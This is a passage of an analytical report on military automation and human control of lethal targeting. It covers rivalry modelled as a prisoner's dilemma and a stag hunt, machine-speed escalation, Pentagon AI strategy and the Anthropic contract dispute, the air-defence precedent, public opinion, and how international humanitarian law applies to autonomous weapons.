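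Deliberately planting errors for supervisors to catch is the most promising idea, but also the least tested. Hawley reports that after the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the system and training with "unbriefed surprises". The recommendation came from an inquiry, not a trial comparing crews trained with and without surprises. Indirect support comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A highly accurate machine gives its supervisor almost no practice in catching mistakes, and planted errors would provide some.

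Planted errors would also let a force measure how often a supervisor misses wrong recommendations. This is hard to measure with real recommendations because the force seldom knows which were wrong. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably between 10 and 34 per cent. If the reviewer misses 40, it is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. Fifty cases are therefore enough to tell the careful reviewer at the start of this section from the careless one. The staff would need a reliable way to withdraw each planted target before anyone could strike it. They should also count wrongly rejected targets, since a reviewer who expects traps may start refusing everything.

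None of these remedies works if refusing a target damages a career. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and nobody pursued the suggestion. A commander who reports the number of targets struck each day could also report the reviewers' miss rate, so that people would see if hurrying the reviewers made them miss more.

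## How rivalry, institutions and precedent spread automation

Giving reviewers more time to refuse targets slows a force down, and a force will hesitate to give them that time if it expects a rival to exploit the delay. Rivalry can therefore push two forces to automate even when both would prefer that neither did. Whether this happens depends on a few facts, which a simple model can identify.

### Two games

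Suppose two forces must each choose between keeping human approval for attacks and letting their weapons select targets. In this illustrative example, a force gains 3 if it alone automates and loses 6 if only the other does. A force that automates also suffers losses from accidents, such as attacks on its own troops. If both automate, each loses another 1 because their weapons might provoke each other. The table shows the result for one force.

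| This force | Its rival | Result if accidents cost 1 | Result if accidents cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | 0 | 0 |
| Automates | Keeps approval | 2 | −1 |
| Keeps approval | Automates | −6 | −6 |
| Automates | Automates | −2 | −5 |

With an accident penalty of 1, each force does better by automating, whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't automate, and −2 instead of −6 if the rival does. Both therefore automate and get −2, although both would have got 0 by not automating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to automate don't help on their own, because each side does better by breaking its promise.

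When accidents reduce the payoff from automating by 4, a force's best choice depends on its rival. It does better to hold back if it expects the rival to hold back (0 rather than −1), and to automate if it expects the rival to automate (−5 rather than −6). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Restraint is the better choice if the force thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. That threshold rises to 75 per cent if accidents reduce the payoff by 3.5. If they reduce it by more than 5, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

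Safer weapons can leave both sides worse off. If engineers reduce the harm from accidents from 4 to 1, the payoffs of two forces that had trusted each other fall from 0 to −2. A larger advantage from automating alone has a similar effect. If the harm from accidents stays at 4 and that advantage rises from 3 to 5, the −1 in the table becomes 1 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even when accidents do little damage. Suppose the results in the table cover a year, and the rival automates as soon as it discovers a breach. A force that cheats unnoticed for three months gains 0.5 in that time and loses 1.5 over the other nine, so it ends the year at −1, worse than if it had kept its promise. If it hides the breach for nine months, it ends the year at 1.

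Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give reasons to expect the prisoner's dilemma. Autonomy may come down to a checkbox in a program, so an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. States would not let inspectors read their weapons' code, and they could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Swarms of cheap drones also favour the attacker, because they can come from many directions at once without risking the attacker's soldiers.

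One proposed, partial answer to the verification problem is a "glass box", a recorder in each weapon that stores what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. A state under suspicion would hand the encrypted records to an international body. The records could expose a force that had used autonomous targeting, but not one that had the software ready and had not yet used it. However, a rival can copy, steal or switch on a program far faster than it can build a bomber. The advantage of going first may therefore not last long, which helps restraint.

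The risk of accidents supports modelling the rivalry as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could attack friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the decision chain.

American officials have described both games. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events outran human reactions, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he reasoned like a player in a stag hunt when he added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that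 is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In it, the department tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That instruction covers military AI in general, most of which does not select targets, and the strategy contains no estimate of either risk.

### Escalation at machine speed

The assumed cost of 1 for weapons that provoke each other could be far too low. Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two hostile swarms operate close together. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, the swarm evades or fires, and the other swarm responds. Neither side can test the encounter beforehand because neither has the other's software.

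Civilian programs have already entered such loops. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer stress that rival states, unlike traders on a stock exchange, have no authority that can halt them all at once.

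The danger depends on how strongly and how fast the programs respond. Suppose each side answers an attack with one 10 per cent larger, and each answer takes a second. After a minute, the attacks are about 300 times as large. If a person needed a minute to approve each answer, the attacks would have grown by only 10 per cent in that time. But if each answer is 10 per cent smaller than the attack before it, the exchange fades to almost nothing within a minute, much sooner than it would with human approval. A state could therefore reduce the risk by capping its own weapons' responses, although this would put it at a disadvantage against a rival without a cap. Altmann and Sauer doubt that leading powers would agree to keep their swarms apart or to exempt nuclear forces from autonomous attack, because doing so would mean giving up too much capability.

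Their argument also relies on the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false reports of nuclear attacks. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time to do so because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. However, these cases are a one-sided sample, since a false alarm that people had acted on would have been recorded as the start of a war. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to check and still shot down an airliner.

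Another reply is that leaders may react more calmly to the loss of a machine. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, partly because the drone had no crew. But Altmann and Sauer think unmanned weapons make leaders readier to use force in the first place, and they cite war games that support this. Both effects may be real. For example, if incidents became three times as common but each was half as likely to lead to war, the risk of war would rise by half.

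The mechanism also needs two sides with autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer concede. The front in Ukraine is a poor test because the two sides are already at war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys constructs five scenarios in which autonomous weapons might change a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Scenarios can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often it would. Sauer nevertheless concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. That judgement is reasonable for swarms near nuclear forces, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but weaker for a gun that can only shoot down missiles.

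### How the Pentagon rewards speed

Within a military, the pressure to automate comes more from budgets, deadlines and promotions than from strategic calculations about rivals. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the January strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly seven leading projects deploy their software and complete their operational cycles. One of these projects develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. The office reports the results to the deputy secretary every month and ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact.

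Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, future funding decisions will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their mission. The strategy does not order any measurement of wrong targets or civilian harm. The Pentagon's cost assessors will review the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy. The strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

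The Department of the Air Force has passed this message down. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink writes that he expects every leader to "dismantle barriers" and that carrying out the strategy "is not optional".

These documents are strong evidence for the first step of the argument from efficiency, in which a force adopts a standard and acts on it, but weaker evidence for the third, in which it automates the decision to use force. Much of the strategy concerns data catalogues, hiring and office software, and it contains no order for commanders to stop approving strikes. But a project leader whose ranking depends on cycle time has a reason to shorten every human step, including the approval of strikes.

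### China and Russia

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), an American think tank, compares the Pentagon's strategy with China's. China uses state-directed projects, competitions and procurement to turn advances in civilian AI into military capability, then spreads the results through contracts and experiments guided by doctrine. The Pentagon lacks such central control over its many services and agencies, so it hopes a few fast projects will force the rest to follow. The institute thinks the Pentagon could plausibly overtake China this way, through faster learning and replacement, but sees serious risks in carrying out the strategy.

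China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that warfare would become "intelligent", a term Chinese strategists use for war in which AI shapes command and weapons. Yet Bode and Huelss list China among the 30 states that had supported a ban on autonomous weapons by January 2021, noting that China wanted to ban only their use. Such a ban would let a state develop the weapons and keep them ready. A state that preferred to honour the ban as long as its rivals did, as in a stag hunt, would have reason to want these terms as insurance against a rival's breach, but so would a state that intended to cheat.

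Russian doctrine inherited the Soviet idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which links sensors, command posts and long-range weapons so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. The idea favours speed but does not specify who approves the strike. The reported role of operators also varies between Russian weapons. The Tyuvik's developers say that operators choose its targets, while Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as autonomous.

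All three countries value speed, and the American strategy calls military AI a race. But to show that rivalry caused a particular decision to automate, researchers would need evidence that one military changed its rules on human approval because of what another had done. The three governments have published no such evidence.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in Maven, refused to accept this without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

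In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both troops and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

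The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said Anthropic was putting critical operations at risk. If Parnell was right, the exception would not have blocked anything the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The dispute was about who sets the limits. "Lawful" is also a looser limit than it may sound, because no American statute requires a person to approve each attack. The requirement for human judgement comes from the Pentagon's own weapons directive, which the White House has since told it to rewrite.

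On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Two courts then reached different conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim".

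The appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

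The government's best argument against Anthropic appears in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A commander could be in trouble if software refused a task mid-operation, but a contract that rules out a use in advance lets the commander plan without it. Amodei also wrote that, to his knowledge, neither exception had held up the military's use of Claude.

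Both sides also relied on the same weakness in the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worries the model is "still unpredictable" and that his colleague Neomi Rao calls it "a fundamental black box". The judges treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model choose targets.

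Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other suppliers now know how much a refusal can cost, so they may drop similar limits without a public dispute. A permissive contract removes one point at which someone outside the force could refuse, though it does not put a model in a weapon.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the American armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or navy, and that the services will create new career paths for specialists in autonomy. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss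 ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command.

The official mission of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" that "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Vincent (2026) obtained the 30 November memo containing this wording and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more than one's own side, for example by forcing it to fire a million-dollar missile at a cheap drone. The mission covers endurance and cost but doesn't specify who selects the targets, so the command could fulfil it with remotely piloted drones.

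Its effect on targeting is likely to be indirect. Thousands of officers may come to owe their promotions to unmanned systems, which would give them a professional interest in more autonomy when a jammed link or a shortage of pilots limits those systems. The same officers could also become the people who best understand how such weapons fail.

The command does not exist yet. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. A new command of this kind needs legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. But the idea has support beyond Hegseth. In June the Senate Armed Services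 Committee had already proposed a robotics command responsible for training and doctrine.

### Air defence as a precedent

Weapons in use for decades may do more than new institutions to define normal practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that states agree on the need for human control but not on how much is enough, and that the use of existing weapons has quietly set a standard. Designers began automating air defence in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to respond. Today 89 states operate air defence systems. In the French Crotale, for instance, software makes all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor.

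Bode identifies three ways automation weakened operators' control. Their job became long stretches of idleness broken by sudden demands, so they lost track of the situation. The systems became too complex for them to follow, and the time to make a decision shrank to a few seconds. Armed forces kept buying the systems anyway. In her account, having a person in this position came to count as adequate control, although no government had publicly argued that it should.

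In the *Air and Space Power Journal*, US Navy commander Jason Highley disputes the version of this argument in Bode and Huelss's 2022 book. They studied five failures, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Highley objects that human error was a root cause of all five, so they are weak evidence against automation and may even support it. He adds that Bode and Huelss ignore the far more numerous successes. He also argues that Aegis does only what people have prescribed, that its crew can leave the automatic mode at any time, and that its records show unambiguously why it acted.

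Highley is right that five failures cannot establish a failure rate. But his point about successes does not refute the claim about precedent, because people have more reason to regard automatic modes as normal if those modes usually work. Human error does not rule out automation as a cause either, since Bode argues that automation left people with a job they were likely to do badly.

Other parts of the case for precedent are weaker. Showing that the standard fell requires knowing how well crews identified aircraft before automation, and the five cases do not include that comparison. Highley also points out that the public had decades to object to these systems. Bode and Huelss can answer that they would expect silence about a norm that nobody debates. But if they count silence as support and would count protest as proof of a problem, it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. The Pentagon's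 directive is some evidence against a general spread, because it exempts supervised missile defences from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons still need.

A change in how the Turkish company STM markets its Kargu-2 drone suggests that public expectations still matter. Bode reports that STM once advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report on its use in Libya, the company said that an operator carried out its missions in full. STM evidently thought it wiser to say that a person was in control, whatever the drone can do.

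Several kinds of evidence could settle whether the precedent of air defence has reduced the human review expected for other weapons. Historians could compare requirements and training manuals since the 1960s to see whether the time allowed for human decisions shrank, including for weapons not used against incoming missiles. They could also check whether planners cite air defence as a model in official justifications for newer weapons. Researchers could ask air defence officers and infantry officers how much review a drone strike on a vehicle needs. If the air defence officers accepted less, and the gap grew with their years of service, the precedent would probably be shaping their views. If the two groups agreed, its influence would seem limited to missile defence.

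### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey to show how far public opinion would hinder military automation. The polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

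That last use was the least popular in every country. Support fell when a use became lethal and fell most sharply when no person was involved. People clearly still care about human control after decades of automatic air defence. Still, only Britain's average answer, 3.89, was below the middle of the seven-point scale. The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met stronger objections on principle.

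People who thought machines should never make decisions about life and death were less willing to accept fully autonomous force, but hardly differed from others in their overall view of military AI. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, but people who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may consider AI too dangerous to leave to rivals, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Their data cannot confirm this, since people may also rate both the risks and the usefulness of AI highly because they think it is important.

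One survey cannot show whether military practice is changing public opinion. Altmann and Sauer cite an older poll in which most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, 40 per cent of them strongly, but it asked a different question, so comparing the two surveys does not establish a trend. Repeating the same questions every few years would show whether opinion is changing. Pollsters could also tell a random half of respondents that ships have had automatic guns since the late 1970s. If that half were more accepting of autonomous attacks on vehicles or soldiers than the other half, that would be direct evidence that precedent affects public opinion.

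### Resistance inside the forces

Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Obedience to orders is as much a procedural norm as efficiency is, and a weapon violates that norm when it attacks something its commander did not intend. Fear of such mistakes kept an operator in charge of South Korea's Super aEgis II gun.

Cancelled programmes are harder to interpret. The US Navy's X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in the air. But in 2016 the Navy gave up its plan for a carrier-based strike drone and ordered an unmanned tanker instead. Bode attributes several American cancellations to reluctance to let machines decide to kill. The Navy also needed tankers, though, and they were cheaper and easier to build, so the case does not show that reluctance was decisive.

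Some of the warnings come from senior people. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief in the Anthropic case, according to a D.C. Circuit order (2026). The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief on the government's side, which suggests that this one did not support the Pentagon. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones, whose superiors have told them to dismantle barriers, so public statements may understate the doubts inside the force.

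Congress has taken up some of these concerns in a draft defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would require the systems to record how they selected targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would give more work to the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds.

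The bill would have the Pentagon study how the use of AI affects soldiers' essential skills. This is its least noticed provision, but it may matter most for whether forces can reverse course. A crew can switch off an automatic mode in seconds, but if nobody has identified aircraft or built a target file by hand for ten years, the force will be left with people who cannot do the job. They will then do worse than before in the next comparison with the machine, and the case for automation will look stronger than it did at first.

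## The law of war and the efficiency argument

International humanitarian law (IHL) has no general exception for efficiency, so a force can have good military reasons to automate and still break the law by doing so. But some IHL rules require only what is "feasible", and another depends on how civilian harm compares with military advantage. Supporters of automation can therefore argue that a faster or more precise weapon changes what the law requires.

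### The rules and whom they bind

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules cover any weapon. Its definition of an "attack" includes violence in defence as well as offence, so the rules on attacks also apply when a ship shoots at a missile.

| Rule | Articles | What it requires | Standing as customary law |
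|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives | Widely accepted |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Widely accepted, though states disagree about how to count the advantage |
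| Precautions in attack | 57 | Verify targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise incidental civilian harm, call off attacks that turn out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit | Core duties widely accepted |
| Weapons review | 36 | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Disputed |

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature, but a hotel qualifies only while it serves a military purpose, such as housing troops. The law also protects combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

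The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as binding, still applies to the United States. According to its casebook, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, holds that the rules on conducting hostilities are also customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees with the ICRC about autonomous weapons but also considers the precautions in Article 57(2) binding on every state.

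The status of weapons reviews is less certain. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls them a legal obligation "for many states", without saying whether they bind all states. The Protocol also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which describes the wider duty as assessing whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. The difference matters to a programmer, who has to decide what a weapon does when its sensors cannot establish whether a person is a civilian.

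### Whether a person has to decide

The ICRC interprets the rules as requiring human judgement about every attack. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC therefore considers that the attack begins at activation, and that the user must judge in advance every strike that could follow, wherever and whenever the weapon is active.

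Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a person to perform it. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible", and that machines may one day do the analysis at least as well as people. He adds that states at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have never agreed that the law requires a person to select targets.

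The wording of Article 57 partly supports both. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Jensen cites the negotiations, where delegates argued about which ranks this covered. Switzerland feared that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The delegates were plainly thinking of people. But a commander who orders an autonomous weapon into battle is also deciding on an attack, and the article does not specify how much of the analysis that commander may leave to software.

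The American government's position lies between the two. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, reports that American diplomats think existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. But in March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They also continued to oppose any fixed threshold. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

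The United States accepts more of a human role than Jensen does, but leaves its extent open. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon's weapons directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The standard may also change often, because the June 2026 memorandum ordering a new directive within 90 days also requires a yearly review, according to CSIS. States did not settle the dispute at the CCW conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

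### Too fast to check

The law requires only feasible checks. According to the argument from speed, it therefore requires no human check of the target when a weapon selects and fires within a second, because no person has time to make one.

Feasibility limits several duties in Article 57, including the duty to verify targets. In CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. But the bans on attacking civilians and on launching disproportionate attacks have no such limit. Doing everything feasible does not give a crew the right to strike a building if they still cannot tell whether it is a barracks or a school.

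It also matters whether the time shortage existed before the force chose its weapon. Suppose an enemy truck will stay parked in a street for an hour, and two drones are available. One strikes within a second of finding the truck, and the other waits a minute for an officer's approval. An officer who sends the first drone has no time to check its target, but the check was feasible when the weapon was chosen, because the officer could have sent the second drone.

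The ICRC argues that the use of an autonomous weapon "cannot itself justify a failure to take precautionary measures", including measures that another weapon would have made feasible. If a weapon acts too fast for a person to intervene, it says, the rules "may require" the attacker to choose a different one. This interpretation prevents a force from reducing its legal duties by buying faster weapons. It is the ICRC's, not a court's, but it fits Article 57, which covers the choice of weapon as well as the moment of firing.

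The conclusion is less clear if the truck will leave in 30 seconds. Waiting a minute would then mean losing the target, and the definition of feasibility allows the commander to consider that. The commander has a better reason not to wait if the truck is about to launch rockets than if it is carrying blankets. Even then, the commander needs enough information to believe that the truck is a lawful target.

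The case is harder if the force owns only the fast drone. Article 57 regulates military operations, and the official commentary, as quoted by Jensen, describes these as activities carried out "with a view to combat". That description is hard to apply to a purchase made ten years before the war. A commander may therefore have no feasible way to add a human check, through no fault of their own. The commander must still keep the drone away from places where it might strike civilians unlawfully, or leave it on the ground. A weapon that leaves no time for checking may thus be lawful in fewer places than a slower one.

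The same reasoning applies to a shortage of reviewers. If most of a day's targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, the staff could strike fewer today and spend longer checking each one. A commander can defend the faster pace by showing that it brings a concrete and direct military advantage, such as destroying launchers before they fire, but a higher daily total is not in itself such an advantage.

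### A duty to use the better machine

Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. If an autonomous weapon would cause less harm than the alternatives, it seems to follow that a force must use it.

This argument has some force when a commander has two weapons available that would achieve the same result. Suppose a guided bomb would probably kill six civilians near a barracks and a small autonomous drone would kill two. A commander who chose the bomb out of habit would have trouble defending that decision. But the rule covers weapons the commander can practicably use, and lawyers do not generally read it as a duty to buy better ones. Military considerations also count. A commander with ten precise drones and a hundred ordinary bombs may save the drones for targets in towns, where they would spare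 more people.

The comparison has to include every practicable option. If an officer's veto would reduce the expected deaths from two to one and delay the strike by a minute, the rule favours the drone with the veto, provided the delay does little harm. But in the face-matching experiment, people who could overrule a recognition system were less accurate on average than the system alone. If a force found the same effect in target identification under realistic conditions, the duty to verify targets would be an argument for giving the officer less say.

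Incidental harm is harm to civilians near a lawful target, so a claim that software identifies targets better falls under the duty to verify targets rather than the rules on incidental harm. The claim needs evidence from places like the one where the force will fight, not just studies of soldiers' misconduct.

American diplomats have not claimed that such a duty exists. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States maintained only that new technology can help forces comply with the law. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* takes the opposite view, that military AI and other new technologies often increase the risks to civilians. Both claims are too general for a commander to use in choosing a weapon for a particular street.

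Article 57 can also count against autonomy. The ICRC argues that the rule may require a force to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly switch off over one that nobody can stop, or to use a non-autonomous weapon if that would let the force warn civilians. The article requires a comparison for each attack and does not favour any class of weapon in advance.

### Compliance as an error rate

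If a military staff wrongly identifies five targets in a thousand and a program only one, the program seems to comply better with the law. Such figures are useful for assessing identification. The ICRC regards reliable target selection as critical to deciding whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A force cannot establish that reliability without testing.

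The Protocol sets no permitted error rate, and it applies to each attack separately. A commander who knows that one of a thousand targets is a school cannot justify striking it on the grounds that the other 999 are correct. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on what the attacker could reasonably have foreseen, so a crew that checks carefully has not necessarily broken the law if it kills a civilian whom nobody could have expected. Firing into a crowded street without looking may well be unlawful, even if the shell hits only soldiers.

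Testers also need to know the right answer before they can score a program, and lawyers sometimes disagree about it. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may be hard to distinguish in sensor data from one about to raise it. Legal protection can also depend on motive, which even an accurate camera recording may not show. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps this protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft.

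Proportionality is harder still to score because it weighs deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects against military advantage, which has no natural unit. A programmer could give the destruction of a rocket launcher ten points and allow one expected civilian death for every five points, so the program would accept two deaths. If the programmer allowed one death for every two points, it would accept five. Trials could test whether the program predicts deaths correctly, but not whether the exchange rate is right. Testers could compare its answers with those of experienced officers, but this would measure only agreement with the officers, who may disagree with one another.

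The expected civilian harm and the military advantage also change over time. A launcher beside a market may have 40 people around it at noon and only one at three in the morning. Destroying it while it is loaded may save a base, but destroying it may achieve little once it is out of rockets and its army is retreating. A label of "proportionate" can therefore become wrong even if the launcher has not moved.

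Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a program can learn these principles because the precise labels it would need "almost cannot exist by design", since the law leaves room for context and judgement. Jensen concedes that there may be technical limits but sees no insurmountable legal obstacle. A commander could, for instance, avoid most of the problem by forbidding the weapon to strike if it detects any civilian within 200 m. Testers could then measure how often it detects people at that distance.

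Such a rule is much easier to program than proportionality, but it would prevent the force from attacking many lawful targets. It would also not account for people inside buildings or harm elsewhere. Foreseeable indirect effects count under the law, so an attack that cuts the power to a hospital may be disproportionate even if nobody is within 200 m.

States also disagree about how broadly to assess the military advantage of an attack. The ICRC reports that Britain, France, the United States and others consider the attack as a whole rather than strike by strike. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage by itself but help open a route for an entire air raid. The ICRC accepts this reasoning for a group of strikes on one composite target, such as an air-defence network, but insists that the attack have definite limits. Otherwise, a force could justify almost any strike by its contribution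 to winning the war.

### An incoming missile and a six-hour search

The rules give different results for two uses of autonomy that the American directive places in the same broad category. In the first, a warship's crew switches on its automatic gun because missiles may arrive within minutes. The gun can fire only at objects approaching quickly within a certain sector.

An enemy missile is a military objective by nature and remains one in its last ten seconds of flight. The enemy has imposed the time shortage, so the argument from speed is sound for those seconds. But the crew has no excuse for poor preparation, since they can find out in advance where friendly aircraft are and narrow the gun's sector.

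The legal wording also differs slightly for operations at sea or in the air. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, notes that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions in these operations instead of "all feasible" ones. The US Commander's Handbook also uses the phrase "all reasonable precautions". But the "all feasible" standard applies again if the operation may affect civilians on land. A ship's crew firing interceptors over a harbour town therefore has to consider where they may come down.

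In the second case, a crew sends a munition to search above a town for six hours and attack military radars without further approval. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes a real weapon of this type, Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it much more problematic than defences against missiles and shells such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. States have not challenged the autonomy of those defences in international talks.

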